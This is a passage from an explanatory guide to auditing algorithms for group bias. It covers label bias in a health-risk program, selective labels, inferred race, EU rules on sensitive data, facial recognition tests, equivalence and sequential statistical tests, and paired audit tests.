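The program was well calibrated for cost but not for health, so an auditor who tested it only on cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have passed it. Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. This was because the program predicted spending, and the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, the demands of work, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

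To estimate the effect, they simulated a program without this fault. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, they replaced the healthiest white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which a real program has to predict, so it doesn't show what a corrected program would achieve, though people often quote it that way. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergencies and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share,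 but it stayed well below 46.5%.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, Optum, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reported that New York's financial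 regulator told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it.

Cost was an understandable choice of label, because saving money was one aim of the programme and the industry commonly judged such tools by how well they predicted spending. But care management does not reduce total costs and works mainly by preventing medical crises, so illness was closer to what the hospital needed to know. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, conclude from this that an audit should record who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the real goal.

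### Looking for a biased label

The same method works for the screener if the employer has a second measure of ability. The employer could give a typing and software test to applicants whom recruiters had rated, and compare the scores of people with the same rating. If those in B score higher, the recruiters have been marking B down. The second measure needs checking too, since a test on unfamiliar software may put one group at a disadvantage.

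When several labels are available, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a way to compare them on a small sample. It applies a measure called AEquity to the health-cost case, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. The measure helped identify the label that produced the least bias. AEquity can only compare labels already collected, so an employer with only recruiters' ratings would gain little.

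Other methods look for suspicious patterns within a single set of labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests one on medical images in which annotators had outlined the area of interest. Without a set of correct answers, the method found which subgroup had more errors and whether the outlines tended to be too large or too small. Its results indicate possible bias but don't estimate the error rate, and it works only as long as the errors can be told apart from the real pattern in the images. A method like this could miss a bias against career breaks if every recruiter had always penalised them, because the ratings would look perfectly consistent.

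Adding more inputs doesn't fix a bad label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case, and its title warns against using every available input. For instance, a patient's distance from the hospital may help predict spending because people who live far away go less often. Including distance could make the cost predictions more accurate but the ranking by need worse.

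### Outcomes that nobody sees

Accurate labels can also be missing for most of the people an evaluation needs to cover. The employer finds out who can do the job by interviewing applicants, so it never learns whether those the screener rejected could have done it. Likewise, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Himabindu Lakkaraju and four colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

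For version 3, the employer would know that 400 of the 500 people selected from A were qualified, and 240 of the 380 from B. That is enough to calculate precision but not the true positive rate. If the employer used only the labelled applicants, it would get a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, because the screener selected everyone known to be qualified.

Without further data, the employer can still calculate bounds. At one extreme, no rejected applicant was qualified. At the other, all of them were:

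- In A, the true positive rate is between 400/(400 + 500), or 44%, and 100%.
- In B, it is between 240/(240 + 620), or 28%, and 100%.

These ranges narrow under the modest assumption that the screener does no worse than a lottery. Rejected applicants are then no more likely to be qualified than selected ones from the same group, and the lower bounds rise to 50% and 38%. The ranges are still far too wide for the records to support a 5-point margin.

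Interviewing some rejected applicants at random is more informative. If the employer interviews 100 from each group, it should find about 20 qualified people in A and 10 in B. Each represents 5 qualified people among all those rejected in A, or 6.2 in B, so the screener missed about 100 in A and 62 in B. The estimated true positive rates are 80% for A and 79% for B. But with only 10 qualified people in the B sample, B's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 88%, so a real test would need many more interviews.

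If a screener gives scores, the employer can save money by randomly accepting applicants just below the pass mark, since these are the rejected applicants it is most likely to want anyway. The result applies only to that band, though, and a good applicant whose CV the software misread may have scored close to zero. A smaller random sample from the rest of the rejected pool would help find such people. In some fields random acceptance would do harm, for example if a lender gave people loans they could not repay. Bail researchers instead compare similar defendants who happened to come before lenient and strict judges.

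A third option is independent relabelling, in which two assessors score a sample of selected and rejected applications without seeing names, group membership or the screener's decision. The employer then compares how often the two disagree about applicants from group A and from group B. Assessors who see only the CVs will miss any abilities the CVs leave out, but a short work test adds new evidence.

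### When group membership is unknown

Every comparison between A and B also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Asking applicants is usually the best way to find out, but they can decline to answer, and those who expect discrimination may be the most likely to decline. Administrative records are less reliable. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that a patient's race may be missing or wrong in health records.

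Where nobody has asked, analysts often infer race. US law generally bars lenders from asking about it outside mortgage lending, which is one reason the practice spread there. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames with data on where people live:

P(B | surname, area) = P(B | surname) × P(area | B) ÷ (the same product added up over all groups)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to B and 60% to A, and that 0.03% of everyone in B and 0.01% of everyone in A live in her district. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.012% for B and 0.006% for A, so the probability that she belongs to B is two thirds. This calculation assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group.

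Errors in these guesses distort the gap. If they have nothing to do with how the screener treats people, the gap shrinks:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "A" who are really B − share of "B" who are really A)

If 10% of the people recorded in each racial group actually belong to the other, the screener's 12-point gap in selection rates appears as 9.6 points. The measured rates are 48.8% and 39.2%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.80, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule. An employer could therefore pass because its data on race were poor.

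But the errors can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose half of B have distinctive surnames and the screener marks those people down, selecting 30% of them and 46% of the rest of B. If the method recognises only the distinctive surnames and assigns everyone else to A, the measured gap is 18.7 points. The method's overall accuracy doesn't show which way it has distorted the result.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) cites work showing that estimates of the gap between racial groups are biased when race is inferred. Its own analysis of 34 Illinois car insurers found that drivers in minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white zip codes with comparable risk. The paper calls this an illustration rather than a definitive audit of any insurer, because the data describe zip codes and use a proxy for race.

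The best remedy is to ask a random sample of applicants for their group and compare their answers with the guesses. The employer can then estimate both error shares, check whether the errors are related to selection, and correct the gap. In the first example, dividing 9.6 by 0.8 gives the true gap of 12 points. There is no comparable method for disability, and an employer that has not asked applicants about it should report that it has no result.

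### Privacy law and the EU's exception for bias checks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and certain other traits unless an exception applies. The ban does not cover sex or age. Organisations cannot avoid it by inferring a trait, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban includes data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, such as the name of an official's partner. Explicit consent is one exception, but an applicant who fears that refusing will count against her may not be consenting freely. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate exception for monitoring equality of opportunity.

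The EU AI Act added an exception for detecting and correcting bias, and European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote it in July 2026. The old rule, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes recruitment tools. Legal commentary from before the change, such as van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, discusses that version. Under the new Article 4a, a provider may use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary, if it meets six conditions:

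- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
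- It records why it needed the data.

Article 4a also extends the exception to employers and others who use high-risk systems, and to the makers and users of other AI systems. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias they are looking for must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension allows these checks but does not require them. The duties for high-risk recruitment tools do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), but the regulation's preamble states that providers may use the exception earlier to prepare.

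European data protection authorities issued an opinion on the proposal in January 2026, and Mondaq lists the use of sensitive data for bias checks among their key concerns. The final conditions partly address that concern, but they make outside checking harder. A vendor that may not share applicants' ethnicity cannot simply send the file to an auditor, and once it has deleted the data, nobody can repeat the test. One solution is for the employer to keep the group data, run the auditor's code on its own computers and release only the totals. The rules may also change again. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a wider proposal on EU data and privacy law was still going through the legislature in July 2026.

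### Testing on the right people

Good labels and group data are of limited use if they describe the wrong people. British police use software to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software and found large differences in false match rates between ethnic groups. At one of the lower settings, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

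With rates this different, the overall figure depends almost entirely on who is in the test. In a sample that was 90% white, 5% Asian and 5% Black, the overall false match rate would be 0.5%. If the people the police searched for were 50% white, 20% Asian and 30% Black, it would be 2.5% with the same software and settings.

Even a single group's rate depends on who is in the group. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the combined 5.5% reflects a roughly even mix of the two. If nine out of ten searches for Black people were for men, the combined rate would be about 1.4%, and an auditor who saw only that number would miss the high rate for Black women.

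Testing did not ensure that the police would correct the bias. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that the bias had been known for more than a year, and that forces had successfully opposed a measure to address it because the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it describes as having "no statistically significant bias" (Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*). This is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a gap that mattered.

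Two tests of the same technology can also give different results. Essex police paused their live face recognition cameras after a study found racial bias. A separate NPL study of the technology found that it correctly matched Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant (Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). NPL designs its test data to reveal differences by ethnicity, age and gender (*Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*). This makes groups easier to compare, but the volunteers, lighting and camera angles in a planned test may not be typical of an ordinary street.

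In medicine, users often cannot check whether the patients in a system's evaluation match their own. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, 95.5% of which had no demographic information about the patients in their evaluation. *Fairboard* also tested 18 programs that outline brain tumours, using scans from 648 patients. Differences between patients explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of program did, and the programs tended to do worse for patients who had had only a biopsy than for those whose whole tumour had been removed. A hospital with many biopsy-only patients should therefore expect worse results than the published average, even if its patients match the test sample in age and sex.

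For the screener, the employer should compare the test sample with a year of real applicants by group, sex, age, type of job and CV format. The real applicants should include people whose files failed to upload and, where the employer has records, those who gave up halfway through the form. If some applicants are underrepresented in the sample, the analyst can give them more weight, but weighting cannot help with people who are absent altogether.

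### Checks to pass before calculating a metric

The developer should complete these checks before anyone sees whether the system's results differ between groups. Otherwise, the team may question the labels only if the results are unwelcome.

| Check | What would pass for the screener | What to report if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label measure what matters? | A work test agrees with the label equally well in A and B | Selection rates, with a warning that error rates and precision are unreliable |
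| Are outcomes known for rejected people? | The employer has assessed a random sample of them | Precision for those selected, and bounds on the true positive rate |
| Is group membership accurate? | Most applicants reported it, or a sample shows how often the guesses are wrong | The range of gaps that the likely errors allow |
| May the developer use the group data? | It has recorded a legal basis and put the safeguards in place | The groups it could not test, and why |
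| Does the sample match the people affected? | Its make-up resembles a year of real applicants | Results only for the kinds of people tested |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage much of this information, including where their data came from, why it was originally collected and how they prepared it.

A failed check does not show that the system is unjust. It means that the developer has to withdraw or narrow the claim that depended on it. An employer that had never followed up rejected applicants might write:

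> The evidence does not establish equal opportunity between groups A and B. Of the applicants selected, 80% in A and 63% in B were qualified. The employer has not assessed anyone the screener rejected, so the true positive rate could be from 44% to 100% in A and from 28% to 100% in B. The employer has no data on disability and has not tested for disability bias.

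## Showing that a gap is small enough

Even if the employer's data pass these checks, they cover only a sample of applicants. In the invented figures so far, version 3 selected exactly 80% of qualified people in both groups, but another year's applicants might give 81% in A and 78% in B. The employer has to decide whether such a result supports its claim that the true gap is at most 5 percentage points.

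### Why "no significant difference" proves little

An ordinary significance test assumes that the true gap is zero and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With a small sample, the test can miss even a large gap, like the 12-point gap among 100 applicants from each group, so a vendor who wants a clean result has a reason to test as few people as possible. But with 50,000 qualified people in each group, a true gap of 1 point will nearly always be significant, even though the employer has decided that it can accept a gap of 5 points.

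Specialists still make this mistake. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate a confidence region for the gaps between groups and issue a "certificate of fairness" if the region includes zero. In simulations, their regions were more accurate than those from the usual resampling methods. But even an accurately calculated interval could run from 30 points in A's favour to 30 points in B's, and it would still include zero. Huang and Hooker find a similar weakness in draft rules for life insurers in Colorado. The rules compare a racial gap with a 5% tolerance only if the gap is statistically significant, so an insurer with few customers could pass despite a large gap.

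Three of the same statisticians, Tang, Xie and Zhu, have since changed the starting assumption. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) assumes that the gap is within a tolerance fixed beforehand, and declares a violation only if the data show that it is larger. This suits a regulator who is about to fine a company, because it limits the risk of a false accusation to about 5%. The paper also offers more sensitive tests for early warnings, but these raise more false alarms. Too little data will again produce no violation, so the method does not suit a developer who wants to claim that a system is fair. The developer needs an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the gap is too large.

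| Test | Starting assumption | What the data must show | Likely result with little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance test | The gap is zero | The gap is not zero | No difference found |
| Violation test | The gap is within the margin | The gap exceeds the margin | No violation found |
| Equivalence test | The gap is at least as large as the margin | The gap is within the margin | The system does not pass |

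### The precedent in generic drugs

Drug regulators dealt with this problem decades ago. The maker of a generic drug has to show that its product delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. In the 1980s, companies usually tested for a difference and, if they found none, checked whether their study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter.

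Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987) that this method gave absurd results. In his example, the margin was 20 units and the two products differed by 10. The products counted as equivalent in a small study with a standard error of 6, but not in a more precise study with a standard error of 2. The risk of wrongly approving a product also differed from the 5% that many users expected, and could reach about 6% in a study with 12 volunteers and nearly 10% in a larger one.

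Schuirmann recommended two one-sided tests instead, and regulators adopted them. A generic drug generally passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its average blood levels to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

Fairness tests need far more people than these drug studies, because the same volunteer can take both drug products on different days, which removes most of the variation between people. The employer has to compare different people, since an applicant can't be tested as a member of both groups.

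### The test step by step

For the screener, let D be the true positive rate in A minus the rate in B.

1. The employer sets the margin at 5 points before anyone sees the results.
2. The null hypothesis is that the gap is too large, so D is either 5 points or more in A's favour or 5 points or more in B's.
3. The analyst tests each possibility separately, using the observed gap d and its standard error SE. The data rule out an excessive gap in B's favour if (d + 0.05)/SE is at least 1.645, and one in A's favour if (0.05 − d)/SE is at least 1.645.
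4. The screener passes only if the data rule out both.

The standard error measures how much the observed gap would vary from sample to sample:

SE = √[TPR(A) × (1 − TPR(A))/n(A) + TPR(B) × (1 − TPR(B))/n(B)]

Here n counts only the qualified applicants in each group. The two tests are equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has its own 5% risk of error. Only one of those errors is possible at a time because the true gap cannot be too large in both directions.

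With 500 qualified applicants in A and 300 in B, the standard error is about 2.9 points, and the interval extends about 4.8 points either side of the observed gap. The original results, 400 of 500 and 240 of 300, give an interval from −4.8 to +4.8 points, so Version 3 narrowly passes. If the results had been 405 of 500 and 234 of 300, the gap would be 3 points, and the interval would run from about 2 points in B's favour to about 8 in A's. The data would not show that this gap is acceptable, even though it would not be statistically significant.

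Huang and Hooker use three verdicts to deal with such cases. A system passes if the interval lies entirely inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. Anything else is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. The following invented results for the screener show how far these verdicts can differ from a significance test:

| Qualified people (A and B) | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significant? | Verdict |
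|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 500 and 300 | 0 points | −4.8 to 4.8 | No | Pass |
| 500 and 300 | 3 points | −1.9 to 7.9 | No | Insufficient information |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 2 points | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes | Pass |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 6 points | 2.9 to 9.1 | Yes | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 12 points | 8.8 to 15.2 | Yes | Fail |

An employer without enough data should report the interval and collect more. It should not raise the margin to 8 points just because the data happen to support that figure.

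### Justifying the margin

Statistics cannot determine how large a gap is acceptable. Schuirmann left the acceptable margin for drugs to experts in medicine and pharmacology rather than statisticians. Doctors have some idea how much the level of a drug in a patient's blood can vary without harm, but nobody has comparable evidence on how many wrongful rejections a group can fairly bear.

A developer can start by converting the margin into a number of people. Among the 300 qualified applicants in B, a 5-point gap means that the screener rejects 15 more than it would at A's rate. The employer should be able to defend that number to those 15 people, for instance by showing that a smaller gap would require inputs it cannot obtain. If a hundred such employers use the same screener, the number becomes 1,500.

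*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests using the gap in existing practice as a guide, such as the gap in care before a hospital introduces a model. This keeps the system from widening the gap. But if recruiters' rejection rate for qualified people used to be 12 points higher for B, a 12-point margin would let the screener do the same, so the past gap is better as an upper limit than as a target.

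Regulators can also set margins, as the FDA has proposed for pulse oximeters. An employer that borrows a figure should check its original purpose. The four-fifths rule, for example, was not designed to measure tolerable error. A five-point gap also matters more when selection rates are low. A fall from 80% to 75% eliminates about one in 16 of a group's successful applicants, while a fall from 10% to 5% eliminates half. When rates are low, the employer should therefore set a margin for the ratio as well as the difference.

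### How many people the test needs

The power of an equivalence test is the chance that an acceptable system passes it. Version 3 was lucky to pass narrowly, because with 500 and 300 qualified applicants, even a screener with equal true rates would pass only about one time in 20. Any observed gap above 0.2 points would push the interval past the margin.

If the true gap is zero, the number of qualified people needed in each group for 80% power is

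n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [TPR(A) × (1 − TPR(A)) + TPR(B) × (1 − TPR(B))] ÷ margin²

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a bad system to 5%. The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of failing a good system on each side of the margin, or 20% in total. For the screener, n is 8.57 × 0.32 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100. Only 30% of applicants in B are qualified, so the employer needs about 3,660 applicants from that group.

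| Margin | True gap | Qualified people per group | Applicants from B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 points | 0 | 1,100 | 3,660 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 2,280 | 7,600 |
| 2 points | 0 | 6,850 | 22,800 |

The second row uses a slightly different calculation because it assumes a true gap closer to one side of the margin than the other. This plan is more realistic, since few systems have a true gap of exactly zero. The number of people needed rises with the square of the precision, so dividing the margin by 2.5 multiplies that number by more than six.

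The choice of metric also affects how many people an audit needs. Singh and colleagues calculated that an audit of an income-prediction model would need about 1.6 times as many people to compare true positive rates as to compare selection rates, because true positive rates are calculated only from qualified applicants rather than from all of them.

An employer that receives 1,000 applications a year from B would need more than three and a half years of applications to test a 5-point margin, but its claim expires after one year. It could ask the vendor to pool results from employers that use the same version for similar jobs, or it could run the current version on stored CVs from past applicants whose qualifications assessors have checked. Either method tests more people, but the results are less relevant because other employers' applicants, or the employer's own from three years ago, may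 differ from this year's. If neither is possible, the employer should say that it cannot support the claim.

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If the labels were wrong, testing 10,000 people would produce a narrow interval around the wrong gap.

### Choosing in advance, and the ways to manufacture a pass

The 5% limit on wrongly passing a system holds only if the developer chooses the test without seeing the results. A developer who tries several tests and reports the best one is much more likely to pass a bad system.

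*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) shows how much can depend on the metric. It compares results for women and men in models that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. One model, trained to equalise selection rates, had a gap of 0.4 points in selection rates and 32 points in true positive rates. On another dataset, a model had a gap of 8 points in selection rates and 0.1 points in true positive rates. If the margin were 5 points and developers could choose the metric, the developers of both models could claim to have passed.

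A vendor can also get more chances to pass by changing the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. A different seed can produce a somewhat different model from the same data. Suppose a vendor trains ten versions with different seeds, each with a true gap of exactly 5 points, and tests each on a separate sample. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The vendor may choose any version, but it then has to test that version on new data.

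A vendor can also leave out the group with the worst result or merge it with a larger one. When a vendor honestly tests many groups, even a fair system can easily fail. If ten independent group tests each have 80% power, the chance that a perfectly fair system passes them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Raising that to 80% requires about 98% power per test, which takes nearly 2,000 qualified people per group instead of 1,100. The individual tests don't need to be stricter, because if even one group's gap is too large, the system has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all ten. An auditor who accuses a system of violations in particular groups does need to correct for the number of tests, since when there are many accusations, some will be wrong by chance.

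Huang and Hooker's protocol fixes every design choice in advance, and not just the tolerances, as the draft European standard would. For the screener, the employer should write down:

- the metric, the margin and the groups, including combinations such as women in B;
- the version to test, and how the vendor chose it;
- who is in the sample, how assessors will decide who is qualified, and what happens to incomplete records;
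- the formula for the standard error;
- when testing will stop, and what the employer will do if the information is insufficient.

Huang and Hooker also recommend recording the time and model version for every result and storing the dataset with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A dated copy of the plan, held by somebody outside the company, would similarly show whether anyone had changed the choices in it. Analysts can still explore the data afterwards if they label what they find as exploratory and test it on new applicants.

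### Thirty-four insurers and two faulty formulas

Huang and Hooker tried their protocol on car insurance, where a system sets a price instead of making a yes-or-no decision. ProPublica had collected quotes from 34 Illinois insurers in 923 zip codes, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. In 104 of the zip codes, at least half the residents were not white. Average quotes there were 35.5% higher than elsewhere, but insurance losses, by the state's figures, were only 11.6% higher.

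For each insurer, they fitted a regression:

log(premium) = a + b × (minority zip code) + c × log(losses) + d × (Chicago)

Here b measures the gap that remains after allowing for losses and for whether the zip code is in Chicago. The two margins required the gap in premiums to be at most 5% of the average premium, or about $18.50, and the ratio of premiums to be between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed, charging customers in minority zip codes between 9% and 43% more.

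Every insurer got the same result because of the 5% margin. On the ratio alone, 17 would have passed, 9 would have failed and 8 would have had too little information for a verdict. (According to the paper's text, no interval comes near the upper limit for the ratio, but its results table contradicts this.) Some of the 17 charged about 20% more in minority zip codes. A limit that seems strict in hiring can be very lenient for prices, and an insurer allowed to choose its margin after seeing the results would have had an obvious reason to choose the ratio.

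Huang and Hooker object mainly to the usual formula for standard errors, which treats the distance between each price and the regression line as random noise with the same spread everywhere. A pricing algorithm normally gives the same driver the same quote every time, so the distances arise because the real pricing rules are more complicated than the regression, and the misfit may be worse in some places than in others. Huang and Hooker use a "sandwich" formula, which accounts for the misfit at each point. The corrected standard errors were between 31% smaller and 78% larger than the usual ones, so simply enlarging the usual ones would not have reliably corrected them. In this audit, the gaps were large enough for ordinary significance tests to flag every insurer with either formula, but the correction would matter more for a gap close to the margin.

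The screener's true positive rates do not have this problem. The screener always gives the same CV the same answer, but the applicants are a sample. The simple formula for two proportions measures how much the results vary with who happens to apply. An employer that used a regression to adjust for typing skills would need the corrected formula.

The study has limits besides its single imaginary driver. It compared quotes from 2017 with losses from 2012 to 2014, and insurers objected that the statewide loss data did not match their own risk assessments. A gap that remains after such rough adjustment could partly reflect legitimate factors that the researchers could not see.

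### Testing whether an input is a proxy

Once a system has failed, the developer needs to find out why. A regression can test whether an input acts as a proxy for a protected trait. The analyst estimates the input's effect on the result twice, first without the trait in the regression and then with it. If the estimate changes, the input was carrying some of the information about the trait.

Suppose a career break appears to lower an applicant's chance of selection by 20 points when the regression ignores group membership, and by 14 when it includes it. The shift is 6 points, or 30% of the original effect. To judge whether this could be chance, the analyst needs the variance of the difference between the two estimates:

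variance of shift = variance of first estimate + variance of second − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how closely the two estimates move together. Standard practice leaves it out, treating the estimates as if they came from separate studies, even though both use the same applicants and decisions. If each estimate has a standard error of 3 points and their correlation is 0.9, the shift has a standard error of 1.3 points and is clearly real. Leaving out the covariance raises that standard error to 4.2 points, which makes the shift look like noise.

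The same omission hid every proxy effect in the Illinois data. Huang and Hooker tested whether the measure of local losses acted as a proxy for the racial make-up of a zip code. They found no significant shift at any of the 34 insurers with the standard formula, but found one at all of them with the corrected formula. The correction reduced standard errors by 92% on average. For 16 insurers, the shift also exceeded 10% of the original effect, the minimum they had set for calling it substantial.

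This does not prove that 16 insurers used a proxy for race. The researchers tested the state's loss figures because no other rating variable was publicly available, and an insurer's model may use different ones. The 10% threshold was also their own judgement. Nor does a shift show whether an input is unjust. A typing test might shift if groups A and B had unequal access to training, and the employer could still have good reason to use it.

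Ferrara describes a different check for cases where biases cancel out. A screener might penalise B for career breaks but favour B for a particular qualification, leaving the selection rates equal. The analyst first calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the contributions differ between the groups. But this will also happen if people in A and B simply have different legitimate qualifications, so a positive result can help the developer decide where to look but doesn't establish whether the difference is unjust.

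### Groups too small for an ordinary test

Some groups will never supply 1,100 qualified applicants. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how little the data from a small group can show. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 must have at least 9 rejections before the data show that it is at a disadvantage. If the system rejects 90% of all applicants, even 34 rejections in a group of 34 would not be enough.

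For small groups, they replace the usual formula with a Bayesian estimate, which remains usable at sample sizes where the formula is unreliable. The analyst starts with a prior, a description of which selection rates are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. This gives a range of rates and the probability that the true rate falls within it. By default, they use a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. Like the certificates of fairness, their test checks only whether the gap could be zero. A developer should use the same calculation to find the probability that the gap is within the margin.

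Suppose the employer has 20 qualified applicants with a particular disability, the screener selects 16 of them, and the selection rate for everyone else is known to be 80%. The observed gap is zero, but with a flat prior, the probability that this group's true selection rate is within 5 points of 80% is only about 44%.

The employer could get a higher probability by assuming more. If its prior is equivalent to having already seen 100 similar people, 80 of whom the screener selected, the probability rises to 83%. But with that prior, the probability would still be about two thirds if the screener had selected only 12 of the 20, because the prior would outweigh the evidence of a 20-point gap. An informative prior is reasonable if it comes from real results for the same group and a similar system. The employer should choose it in advance, explain where it came from and also report the result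 with a flat prior. With 20 people, neither prior gives a convincing pass, and the employer would learn more by reviewing each rejection by hand.

### Looking at the results more than once

A deployed screener produces new results every week, and the employer will want to check them. Repeated checks invalidate an ordinary test. When there is no gap, testing the accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Similarly, an employer that repeats its equivalence test every month and stops at the first pass gives an unacceptable system many chances to pass by luck.

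Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that allows any number of looks. An imaginary gambler who suspects that the system is unfair starts with £1. Before each pair of results, one from each group, she decides what fraction λ of her money to stake. Her money is then multiplied by

1 + λ × (result for A − result for B)

where a selection counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. With λ at 0.2, she gains 20% if the screener selects only the person from A, loses 20% if it selects only the person from B, and otherwise breaks even. If the true rates are equal, she cannot expect to make money whatever her strategy. A theorem about fair games then limits the chance that she ever reaches £20 to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check her balance after every applicant and declare the system unfair when it reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm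 over the whole audit.

To allow a tolerance, Chugg and colleagues subtract the margin from the difference inside the brackets and run two games, one for each direction. The test finds a violation if the gambler in either game reaches £40, a threshold that keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. If neither does, that does not show that the system is fair. An equivalence test reverses the bets. One gambler bets that the gap in A's favour is less than 5 points, another bets the same about B, and the system passes only when both have reached £20.

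In experiments with credit, census and insurance data, the betting test kept false alarms within the set limit. Ordinary tests repeated without a correction far exceeded that limit, and those with a simple correction for repeated looks usually took longer than the betting test to detect unfairness. The betting test also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. It is less suited to proving that a changing system is still fair, because winnings from the old version are not evidence about the new one. The employer should start a new test whenever the vendor updates the model.

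Sequential tests save the most data when the answer is obvious. Pitsiorlas and colleagues used a different sequential method, with a 5-point margin and up to 4,000 queries. They needed about 200 queries on average to reject models with selection gaps of 17 points, and about 2,400 for gaps of 9 points. For two models with true positive gaps of about 8 points, 70% to 80% of the audits ended without a verdict. Their stopping rules are approximate, so they do not guarantee a particular error rate. In one case, the audit rejected an acceptable model in 2 of 20 runs.

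For the screener, the employer could run a betting test throughout the year to watch for violations, and a single equivalence test on a date fixed in advance to renew its claim. If the betting test detects a violation in March, the employer should withdraw the claim then rather than wait for it to expire.

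## Paired tests and tests of language models

An equivalence test compares different people, so passing it does not show that the screener would make the same decision about one person under two names. To find out, an auditor can submit the same CV twice, first with a surname common in A and then with one common in B, and see whether the decision changes. This paired test needs neither labels nor data on applicants' group membership, so an employer can run it even when its records are poor.

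### From actors to software

Researchers devised paired tests to catch employers and landlords who treated people differently and denied it. In a 1967 study by Political and Economic Planning, a British research institute, English, Hungarian and West Indian testers with similar qualifications applied for the same jobs and homes. Including Hungarians helped the researchers distinguish hostility to foreigners from hostility to Black people. Ten years later, the US housing department sent pairs of Black and white testers to estate agents and landlords in 40 metropolitan areas. But two testers are never quite alike, and they may behave differently if they know the purpose of the study, so economists turned to written applications.

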